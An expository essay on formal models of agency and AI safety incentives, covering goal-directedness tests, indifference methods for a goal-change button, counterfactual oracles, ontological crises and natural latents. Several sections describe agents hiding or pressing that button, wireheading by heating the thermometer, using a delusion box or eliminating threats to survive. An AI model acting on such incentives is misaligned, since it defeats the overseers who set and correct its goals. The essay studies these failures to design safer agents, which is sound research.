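Anyone drawing a causal influence diagram must first decide which node is the decision and which is the utility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify these nodes by experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as an agent could, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

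Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chances of getting the cheese are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Suppose the ice changes and the mouse now slips three times in four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice goes left. The mouse needs a chance to learn this, for example through repeated trials. Otherwise its failure to adapt might show only that it didn't know.

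Two further changes show what the mouse is adapting for. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is, because its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If we instead disconnect its choice from its position, it should also stop responding to where the cheese is. If its policy still changed, it would be for some other reason, since its choice could no longer affect whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as a decision only if the adaptation disappears when they cut the variable off from its effects.

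The heater agent passes this test. If we replace the heater with a cooler and tell the agent, it will stop switching the device on. The man whose shaking hand knocks the switch fails the test, and so does the thermostat whose wiring the electrician reversed. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They take the same view of most reinforcement learning systems. A finished policy does not adapt when the effects of its actions change, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

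To find out whether a trained system contains an operative goal, we have to leave the system as it is, tell it about the change, and see whether it adjusts. Knowing that the training process adapts is useful, but it does not show that the finished system contains such a goal.

The choice of what to count as the agent also affects which incentives a diagram shows. Some learning systems have a *critic* that predicts the reward from each action and an *actor* that takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic learns only to predict accurately, and the actor learns only to follow the critic. Kenton and colleagues show that someone who drew only the critic as an agent could conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, although the two parts together clearly do. A diagram that treats them as a single agent shows this incentive.

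When there are several agents, one agent's policy can also affect an outcome that none of its individual actions affects. Suppose a neighbour controls a boiler that heats both her flat and ours, and we sometimes leave a door open that cools only her flat. She sets the boiler each morning before we touch the door, so opening it today will not warm our flat. But if she knows that we always leave it open, she will set the boiler higher, which will warm our flat too. Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure, which their method analyses incorrectly because it assumes that agents do not exploit such influence. They do not settle which learning systems would discover this influence.

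### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate the score, we need to know what behaviour to expect from an agent with that utility function, without assuming that it always chooses well. For a single decision, MacDermott and colleagues use

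π(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

where π(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it builds in as few other assumptions as possible. We then choose the β that best predicts the agent's behaviour:

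score = average log π(action taken) − log(1/n)

where n is the number of actions and the second term is what a uniform guess would achieve.

Suppose an agent always switches the heater on. The expected utilities are 0.9 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", so the predicted probability of "on" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7β)).

| β | Predicted probability of "on" | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
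| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.69 |

The score is the highest of these values, log 2 (about 0.69), which is the maximum possible for a choice between two actions. An agent that switched the heater on only 80% of the time would score 0.19, with β at about 2.

If we delete the arrow from the switch to the room, both expected utilities are 0.2 and the predicted probability of "on" is 0.5 whatever β is. The score is therefore log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0. The agent may still switch the heater on every day, but we can no longer predict this from a desire for warmth. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero when the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this makes pursuing an unattainable goal indistinguishable from acting at random.

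A high score can also mislead. A switch jammed in the "on" position scores log 2 for warmth, even though it makes no choices. An agent that always leaves the heater off gets the same score, because β can be negative, and a negative β describes an agent that makes the room as cold as it can. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving agents with a negative β a negative score if the difference between seeking warmth and avoiding it matters.

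They interpret the score as how much evidence behaviour provides about what an agent is pursuing. In one experiment, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four along each of two edges, the best policy's score for reaching it fell. More policies would have reached the larger goal anyway, so success was weaker evidence of what the agent was pursuing. The score also depends on which variables we consider. Any policy that does not choose at random can get the maximum score if the utility function can reward the actions it takes.

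MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from those that merely fit past behaviour. For example, if we replace the heater with a cooler, the planning agent would turn it off, but the jammed switch stays on. The switch's score for warmth is still log 2, now with a negative β.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent with the right goal and a working connection to the world can still choose badly if its model of that connection is wrong. The *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains in detail, is an unusual case in which the agent's own reasoning sustains the mistake.

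An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and reasons by proving theorems. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would yield more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent will find such a proof if it searches for long enough, even though one seems impossible.

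Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
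3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this by reasoning about its own code.
4. Löb's theorem says that a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the money. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of this statement spurious. More thinking does not help because the proof contains no error, and experience does not help because the agent never takes the $10 to see what would happen.

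An agent that used conditional probabilities would have a different problem. If it were certain of taking the $5, the expected utility of taking the $10 would be 0 / 0, because it would be conditioning on an event with probability zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the expected utility defined but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it always goes left and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If that is why it always goes left, it has mistaken a sign of damage for an effect of its choice. Pearl's patients would make a similar mistake if they avoided the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

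The heater agent avoids all this by treating its action as an intervention, so it never has to predict which position its code will output. This works well if the designer can mark one node as the agent's decision, but it is harder for an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world. Supposing that a known program gives a different output means supposing something logically impossible, which most theories of counterfactuals don't cover. It is also unclear whether a robot should treat its choice as setting another robot's action when both run the same program and have had the same experiences.

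The proof concerns an idealised agent that searches for theorems about its own code, which ordinary planners do not do. But much simpler systems can also make a mistaken prediction that keeps them from discovering the mistake. If the heater agent starts out believing that the room has a 0.1 probability of being warm with the heater on, which is too low, and 0.2 with it off, which is correct, it will leave the heater off and never collect the evidence that would correct the 0.1. One remedy that *Embedded Agency* considers is to make the agent take each action at random some of the time. The agent can then learn what its actions do if it faces similar choices often enough, but this does not help with a decision it makes only once.

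### Removing an incentive by indifference

Designers sometimes deliberately disconnect something from an agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to influence it. The difficulty is removing only that connection, so that the agent remains useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes agents that plan in an edited version of their world-model. Deleting every utility node from that version would reliably make an agent indifferent, but its reward function would then have no effect on its behaviour.

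Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, discuss methods for making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. Suppose the owner of the heater agent has a button that changes its goal from a warm room to a cool one. The agent expects a utility of 0.9 if nobody presses the button and 0.6, by the new goal, if somebody does. If the probability of a press is p, its expected utility is

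0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 0.9 − 0.3p

so it has reason to hide the button. Now add a payment of 0.3 whenever someone presses it. The expected utility becomes

0.9 × (1 − p) + (0.6 + 0.3) × p = 0.9

and p no longer matters. The agent's actions can still affect the button, and the button still affects its reward, but the payment cancels the difference. This cuts the dependence of expected utility on whether someone presses the button, and the incentive to prevent or cause a press goes with it.

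An agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to protect it. If the easiest way to reach the heater damages the button's cable, the agent will damage the cable, even if another way is only slightly harder. The payment must also match the agent's expectations. With a payment of 0.4 instead of 0.3, its expected utility would be 0.9 + 0.1p, so it would have reason to press the button itself.

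Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe *effective disbelief*, in which an agent behaves as though an event could never happen. This removes the incentive to influence the event, but an agent that acted as if nobody would ever press the button would not prepare to cool the room.

### Counterfactual oracles

The forecaster described earlier, which tries to minimise its squared error, has reason to start a bank run. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle* that is scored only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an event E occurs, people never see the answer, and an automatic system marks it. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

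R′ = I_E × R

where R is the ordinary reward for accuracy and I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the bank would fail with probability 2% if nobody saw a forecast. When E occurs, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of

0.02 × (1 − p)² + 0.98 × p²

A forecast of 2% gives an expected error of 0.0196, and a forecast of 99% gives about 0.96. The 99% forecast used to have the lower error because it caused the failure it predicted, but now it can't affect the outcome before it is scored. The oracle still has reason to be accurate, since it cannot tell in advance whether E will occur. The rarity of E doesn't change which forecast is best, because it scales down the expected reward for every forecast equally.

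*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two linked copies of the world. People read the answer and react to it in only one of them. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so no causal path runs from the answer through its readers to the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

The arrow from the answer to its readers remains, however, because the oracle would be useless without it. Suppose a weaker bank would fail with probability 35% if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle's best answer is 35%, which is above the 30% at which depositors panic, so once they read it the bank fails with probability 99%. The oracle had no incentive to cause the run, but its forecast caused one as a side effect. The forecast is also far too low for the world in which people read it.

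### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term *delicate* for things that are both easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Its method rewards an agent for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part of the world.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so it treats the short way as blocked even after barging. It takes the long way and earns 1.

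This cuts the arrow from the agent's actions to the person's position, but only in the model that evaluates the actions. The agent has no incentive to move the person, but it still responds to where the person is. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally barged into the person by accident and then took the clear path, earning 1.43 on average.

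A penalty for barging would also have worked here. The path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody can say how large the penalty should be or which changes deserve one. The designer must instead specify how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing it in its initial state. The result depends on these assumptions because experiments alone generally cannot measure path-specific effects over several steps.

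Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in the topics they see. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics. They conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They think stability is hard to prove.

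A causal path can also remain partly open when the diagram shows it as cut. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Their diagram has no path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether the path is absent depends on how engineers build the click model. If they train it on records of people whose opinions had already shifted in response to recommendations, its predictions will reflect those shifts. Had people reacted differently, the predictions and the recommender's policy would also be different. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what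 the original user would click, and suggested training it on posts that users see individually.

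## Goals that refer to the wrong thing or to nothing

The heater agent's goal refers to a variable in its model that stands for the warmth of the room. If the agent learns a better model, that variable may disappear, and the goal would then refer to nothing. Defining the goal over sensor readings avoids this problem but gives the agent a reason to tamper with the readings.

### When a new model replaces the old one

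An agent's *ontology* is its account of what states the world can be in. If the agent adopts a new ontology, its utility function might not apply to any of the states it now predicts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about moving atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms, and it is then unclear how the agent should evaluate anything.

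De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old ones. Let U₀ be the old utility function, and let φ(s | t) be the degree to which new state t counts as old state s, written as a probability. The new utility function is

U₁(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) × U₀(s)

so a new state that counts as half of one old state and half of another gets the average of their utilities.

The mapping φ should preserve how actions change states. To test a candidate, we translate a state from the new model into the old one and use the old model to predict what an action would do. We then translate that prediction back with a second mapping and compare it with the new model's own prediction. De Blanc also makes the comparison in the other direction and checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both mappings to minimize the total discrepancy.

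He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect.

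The goal in this test was at an end of the corridor, where the mapping is unambiguous. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second location, the same mapping would have given the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle location about 0.5.

### Where the choice of mapping is arbitrary

A goal can be transferred to the wrong state even when an agent's model has only two states. Suppose an agent wants a lamp in a locked room to be lit but cannot see the lamp. Its old model has two states, lit and dark, and one button that switches between them. Its new model has states A and B, and the same button switches between those. We can map A to lit and B to dark, or the other way round, and both mappings preserve the button's effect exactly. Under one mapping the agent tries to light the lamp, and under the other it tries to keep the room dark.

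De Blanc requires the mapping to ignore the names of the states, which might otherwise determine which mapping to choose. This is reasonable, since the states of a learned model may have no names that a programmer would understand. A visible electricity meter would break the tie, because only one of the mappings would then predict the right readings.

A third state causes a different problem. Suppose the heater agent's old model has two states, cold with a utility of 0 and warm with a utility of 1. Switching the heater on makes the room warm, and switching it off makes the room cold. The new model adds a mild state in between. Switching the heater on now makes the room one step warmer, and switching it off makes it one step colder, except that a warm room cannot get warmer or a cold one colder. The agent's sensor reads only "warm" or "cold", and gives each reading half the time when the room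 is mild.

There are three starting states and two actions, so the old model has six predictions to get right.

| How we treat "mild" | Old model's predictions that hold | The one that fails | Utility of a mild room |
|---|---|---|---|
| As warm | 5 of 6 | "Off" in a warm room | 1 |
| As cold | 5 of 6 | "On" in a cold room | 0 |

De Blanc's measure cannot break this tie either, because it gives the two actions equal weight and the new model looks the same if we turn it upside down and swap "on" and "off". We could also split the mild state equally, giving it a utility of 0.5.

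The agent's choices depend on which of these mappings we pick. Suppose it can use a small heater that is sure to make the room mild, or an old boiler that makes it warm with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it cold. If a warm room is worth 1 and a cold room 0, the boiler has an expected value of 0.6. The agent should use the heater if a mild room is worth 1, and the boiler if it is worth 0 or 0.5. The old goal doesn't specify how good a mild room is, because the old model had no such state. Any mapping therefore gives the agent a new preference.

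De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that both models use time steps of the same length.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard illustration of an ontological crisis is an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification*, an article on the problem, explains that the goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

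Suppose the programmers of a diamond-making agent know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent's model treats carbon as a basic kind of object with no parts, and its utility function counts carbon objects that have four carbon neighbours. The agent then discovers that matter consists of protons, neutrons and electrons. We would want it to conclude that carbon atoms are the atoms with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding*, and says that no one has proposed a formula for it.

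Without rebinding, the agent may act on possibilities that it thinks very unlikely. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% goes to a strange alternative in which carbon is basic after all, and a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. Building a diamond factory would produce a million tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is true. But none of that diamond contains basic carbon, so it is worth nothing to the agent. Another plan might lead to one gram of diamond outside the simulation, if there is an outside. With utility measured in grams,

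EU(factory) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0

EU(other plan) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

so the agent abandons the factory. An agent whose model allowed only universes of basic atoms would make the same choice. For the purpose of choosing actions, giving no value to any difference between outcomes in a universe has the same effect as giving that universe a probability of zero.

Rebinding also involves decisions about value. An agent that knows about neutrons can distinguish carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the usual carbon atom but forms the same chemical bonds. The old goal does not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities we value in people. The agent could ask its programmers if it can still find them, but it would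 have lost track of them too if it identified people by the basic carbon in their bodies.

An agent can face this problem without discovering new physics. A realistic agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines for some purposes and by its materials for others. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about matter, and its utility function might not apply to the new representation.

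### The pointers problem

Human values raise the same difficulty, because people care about things that they represent in their own models. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Our eyes detect light, and from the light we infer trees, cars and other people. In our models these are *latent variables*, which are inferred and not observed directly. Nearly everything we value is in this inferred part of the model.

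People also want these things to be real. A father who wants his daughter to be happy would not be satisfied with merely believing that she is. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy also wants more than the belief that they are, but ghosts do not exist, so it is unclear what would count as fulfilling this goal.

An AI system that tries to help her must therefore plan either with her model of the world, which contains ghosts and may predict badly, or with a better model of its own, in which the things she values may not exist. Ghosts are an extreme example, but Wentworth thinks the problem is general. A utility function that takes latent variables as inputs has no definite meaning outside the model that contains them, unless we can say what they correspond to elsewhere.

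Asking people to compare outcomes does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of a massacre, but not if they leave the massacre out. The system may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. If it instead asks her to rank its possible actions, she has to predict their effects with her own model, and some of the actions may not fit that model. For example, she can't say much about a plan to edit genes if she has never heard of genes.

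We also can't learn everything people care about by watching what they do, since they act on their estimates and only where they have some influence. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers she will never affect, and none of her choices will reveal it.

### Concepts that different models share

The ghost example may make the problem look worse than it usually is. Wentworth himself replies that the concept of a tree refers to a real pattern, since we can learn a good deal about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern and would have reason to use it, because it helps with prediction. A model with limited space cannot store every leaf separately, so concepts that summarise a lot of information are likely to appear in many models.

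Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this reply into a theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition is that once we know Λ, one part gives no further information about the other. The second is that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of it. We can measure the temperature in either region, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the molecules in the other.

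If Λ is natural and Bob's latent variable also explains everything the two parts have in common, Alice can be sure that Λ is a function of Bob's variable, because both parts carry the information in Λ and so Bob's variable must include it. No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob might use a complete description of X₁ as his latent variable, or a complete description of X₂, since either one trivially explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable has to be recoverable in both cases, which is what the second condition requires.

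The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the experiment. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, so the theorem implies that the coin's bias should nearly determine which side it is. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the more common side, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

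This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, since temperature could carry over from classical to quantum physics if both theories predict the same behaviour for two regions of the gas. But someone would still have to find the variable, or combination of variables, that represents temperature in the new theory.

Many things that people value do not meet the second condition. Someone may care whether a missing friend was happy on the day he died, but that fact may not have left traces in two separate places. If it did not, the theorem does not guarantee that another model represents it. A shared concept can also leave hard cases open. Two models may both have a concept of carbon because it is useful in chemistry, but that does not settle whether a diamond maximiser should count carbon-14.

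The theorem alone does not establish the stronger claim that different minds will tend to use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that natural latents suit a system that must pass information through a narrow channel, because any other variable that explained the connection between the two parts would contain at least as much information. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests babies have already picked out most of the things the words might refer to. This is good evidence that people share many concepts, but weaker evidence about AI systems.

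### Valuing the thermometer

Tying the goal to a sensor reading avoids all these translation problems. Suppose the heater agent's utility is 1 if the thermometer reads "warm" and 0 otherwise. The agent can now either switch on the heater or hold a flame under the thermometer, but it has time for only one.

| Action | Probability that the thermometer reads "warm" | Probability that the room is warm |
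|---|---|---|
| Switch the heater on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold a flame under the thermometer | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The agent uses the flame, and on four days out of five the room stays cold. All four links between its goal and its behaviour are in place. The model contains the reading, tracks it accurately, and correctly predicts how each action affects it, and the planner uses the goal to choose actions. The agent is competently pursuing its operative goal, which differs from its stated objective.

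Researchers call interference with a reward signal *wireheading*, after experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from more ordinary *reward hacking*, in which the measurement works as designed but does not capture what the designer wanted. An agent that heated only the corner where the thermometer hangs would be reward hacking. A second thermometer across the room would help with that, but not with an agent that could rewire both displays. For that case, the paper recommends designs in which agents cannot control their reward signals.

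### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their own observations. The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which can replace the real observation with any observation the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau compared four ideal planners that differ in what they value.

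The *reinforcement-learning agent* values a reward that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Suppose that honest work earns 0.9 on average and that the agent thinks the box exists with probability p. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.9p + (1 − p), even if we generously assume that work would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

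p > 1 / (2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.91

and Ring and Orseau assume that it can explore until it is as sure as this.

The *goal-seeking agent* wants to see a particular kind of result, and each step of delay halves the value of seeing it. If honest work would take ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three, using the box is worth at least p/8 and working is worth 1/1024. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever p is above 1/128.

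The *prediction-seeking agent* wants to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box display a simple pattern because the real world would sometimes surprise it.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, because it learns very little from the output of its own program. Their argument covers an ideal version that fully knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that an agent of this type may be the best basis for general AI, but the goal of learning about the room gives an agent no reason to keep the room warm.

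A deluded agent may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. In these environments, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it will stop receiving the maximum reward if something changes its program. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the delusion box, perhaps by eliminating threats.

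They present most of these results as arguments, not full proofs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a formal proposition about a similar incentive. It gives the agent an action called REWIRE that sets every later reward to a fixed value. The agent has an obvious incentive to use it if that value is higher than any reward it could otherwise expect.

Limiting how much an agent can gain from a signal may not stop it from pursuing the signal instead of its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested this with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents had a signal that showed whether their needs were satisfied, and the total reward it could give them was provably capped. In both tasks the agents learned to relieve their needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the experimenters checked.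 Having a signal that they could fill themselves was worse than having no signal. Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because it is the best policy available to them, whereas these agents learned a policy that earned less reward than solving the task would have. A small penalty for resetting the signal made them do the task again. The evidence comes from only two tasks, and nine of the experimenters' preregistered predictions failed.

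### Utility computed from the model

Hibbard proposes to define utility on the inferred state of the environment. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, u_q(h, z) is the utility of that history, and P(z | h, q) is its probability according to the model. If the heater agent values the room's modelled temperature, the last column of the table above applies. The flame is worth 0.2 and the heater 0.9, so it switches on the heater.

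Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their actual state, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about it. He can still enjoy a film, because he knows it is make-believe and does not use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

One of his examples shows how much a delusion can cost such an agent. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false, and the agent can observe it directly. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random, which may be the same as the old one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly anticipates the next value. If it watches the environment, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it earns

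0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

on average. If it keeps replacing its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the variable and earns 0.5. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

This reason for avoiding delusion disappears if the environment is fully predictable. Once the agent has an accurate model of such an environment, it no longer needs to observe anything, and Hibbard accepts that it will place no extra value on observing. In his example, the agent might as well use the box. Full predictability would not make the flame attractive to the heater agent, because the agent still predicts that the room would be cold.

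Hibbard also proves that an agent with any utility function will not choose to replace it if the environment cannot read or change the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges each possible replacement by its current utility function, so it has no reason to adopt one that would make it content with false readings. Hibbard supports his claim that agents of this design avoid delusion with two examples rather than a general proof.

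### What the remedy leaves unsolved

An agent that values a modelled state still needs that model to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a drone whose map labels a motorway as the delivery address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Both have harmless goals, and better information would correct their mistakes.

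Better information may not help if the goal refers to the wrong variable in an accurate model. Suppose the designers teach the heater agent what warmth is by giving it a thousand records labelled "warm" or "cold", all from days when the thermometer was working. The room's temperature and the thermometer's reading fit the labels equally well. If the agent's goal refers to the reading, it will heat the thermometer with the flame, even though its utility is now a function of its model.

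*Ontology identification* suggests specifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Similarly, we could tell the heater agent to value whatever usually causes warm readings. This requires a model that represents causes explicitly, so that a program can search for them. The search may find several candidates, since the air in the room warms the liquid in the thermometer, which in turn produces the readings. The article recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant.

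The agent may also have to identify the variable again as it learns. Hibbard expects real-world agents to keep improving their models, and accepts that a goal may attach to different parts of the model as the model changes. He adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that such a utility function must depend on the agent's whole history, because the model does. New evidence can therefore change how the agent evaluates the past, for example by showing that the room was cold all last winter while the thermometer read "warm".

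The goal can stay attached to the same variable if the new model only corrects a probability, but if that model replaces the variable, the agent faces de Blanc's problem. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem identifies some cases in which a translation must exist, but it gives no general rule for finding the translation or for valuing states that the old model did not distinguish. Levine thinks mathematicians could help by defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for researchers to measure them in AI systems.

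## Goals and beliefs in one model, and wishful planning

The heater agent keeps its utilities separate from its probabilities, so we can change what it wants without changing what it predicts. Some designs instead make the goal part of the model, usually as a special kind of expectation. This gives the goal something in the model to refer to, but the goal can then also change the predictions, so that the agent expects good luck because it wants it.

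### A preference written as an expectation

Active inference began in computational neuroscience as a theory of how brains work. An active inference agent has a *generative model*, which assigns probabilities to what it will observe. Instead of a reward function, it has prior beliefs about preferred outcomes (*Active inference*, 2019). Roughly, the agent expects to be warm and acts so that it will be. This expectation comes true by guiding the agent's own choices, unlike the forecast that starts a bank run. Engineers use the same idea to control machines. In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), adding preferred observations to the model is enough for ordinary inference to produce actions that bring them about.

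Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write the preferred expectation as p̃(o), where o is an observation. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[ln p̃(o)] + information gain

The first term is high if the plan will probably lead to preferred observations. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world.

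Suppose the heater agent can see whether the room is warm, and its preferred expectation gives "warm" a probability of 0.9. We also offer it a second heater that never fails.

| Plan | Chance of a warm room | E[ln p̃(o)] | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both heaters off | 0.2 | −1.86 | 0.50 | −1.36 |
| Use the ordinary heater | 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Use the perfect heater | 1 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

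The agent uses the ordinary heater, even though the perfect one is more reliable, because it treats 90% as a target to match and because it can learn something by looking when the heater is unreliable. A designer who wanted the room warm as often as possible would set p̃(warm) closer to 1. At 0.999, the agent prefers the perfect heater.

The agent therefore has two sets of probabilities for the same observations. One predicts a warm room with probability 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the switch. The other assigns a warm room 0.9 whatever the agent does, and its logarithm works much like a utility function. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) sorts the parameters of such a model into beliefs and values, but calls the distinction somewhat artificial because preferences often count as priors within the model.

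The two sets must also respond differently to evidence. After a week of cold mornings, an ordinary expectation of warmth should fall. If p̃(warm) fell too, the agent would stop preferring warmth. Heating the room and giving up on warmth both bring observation and expectation closer, so the design has to prevent the agent from giving up.
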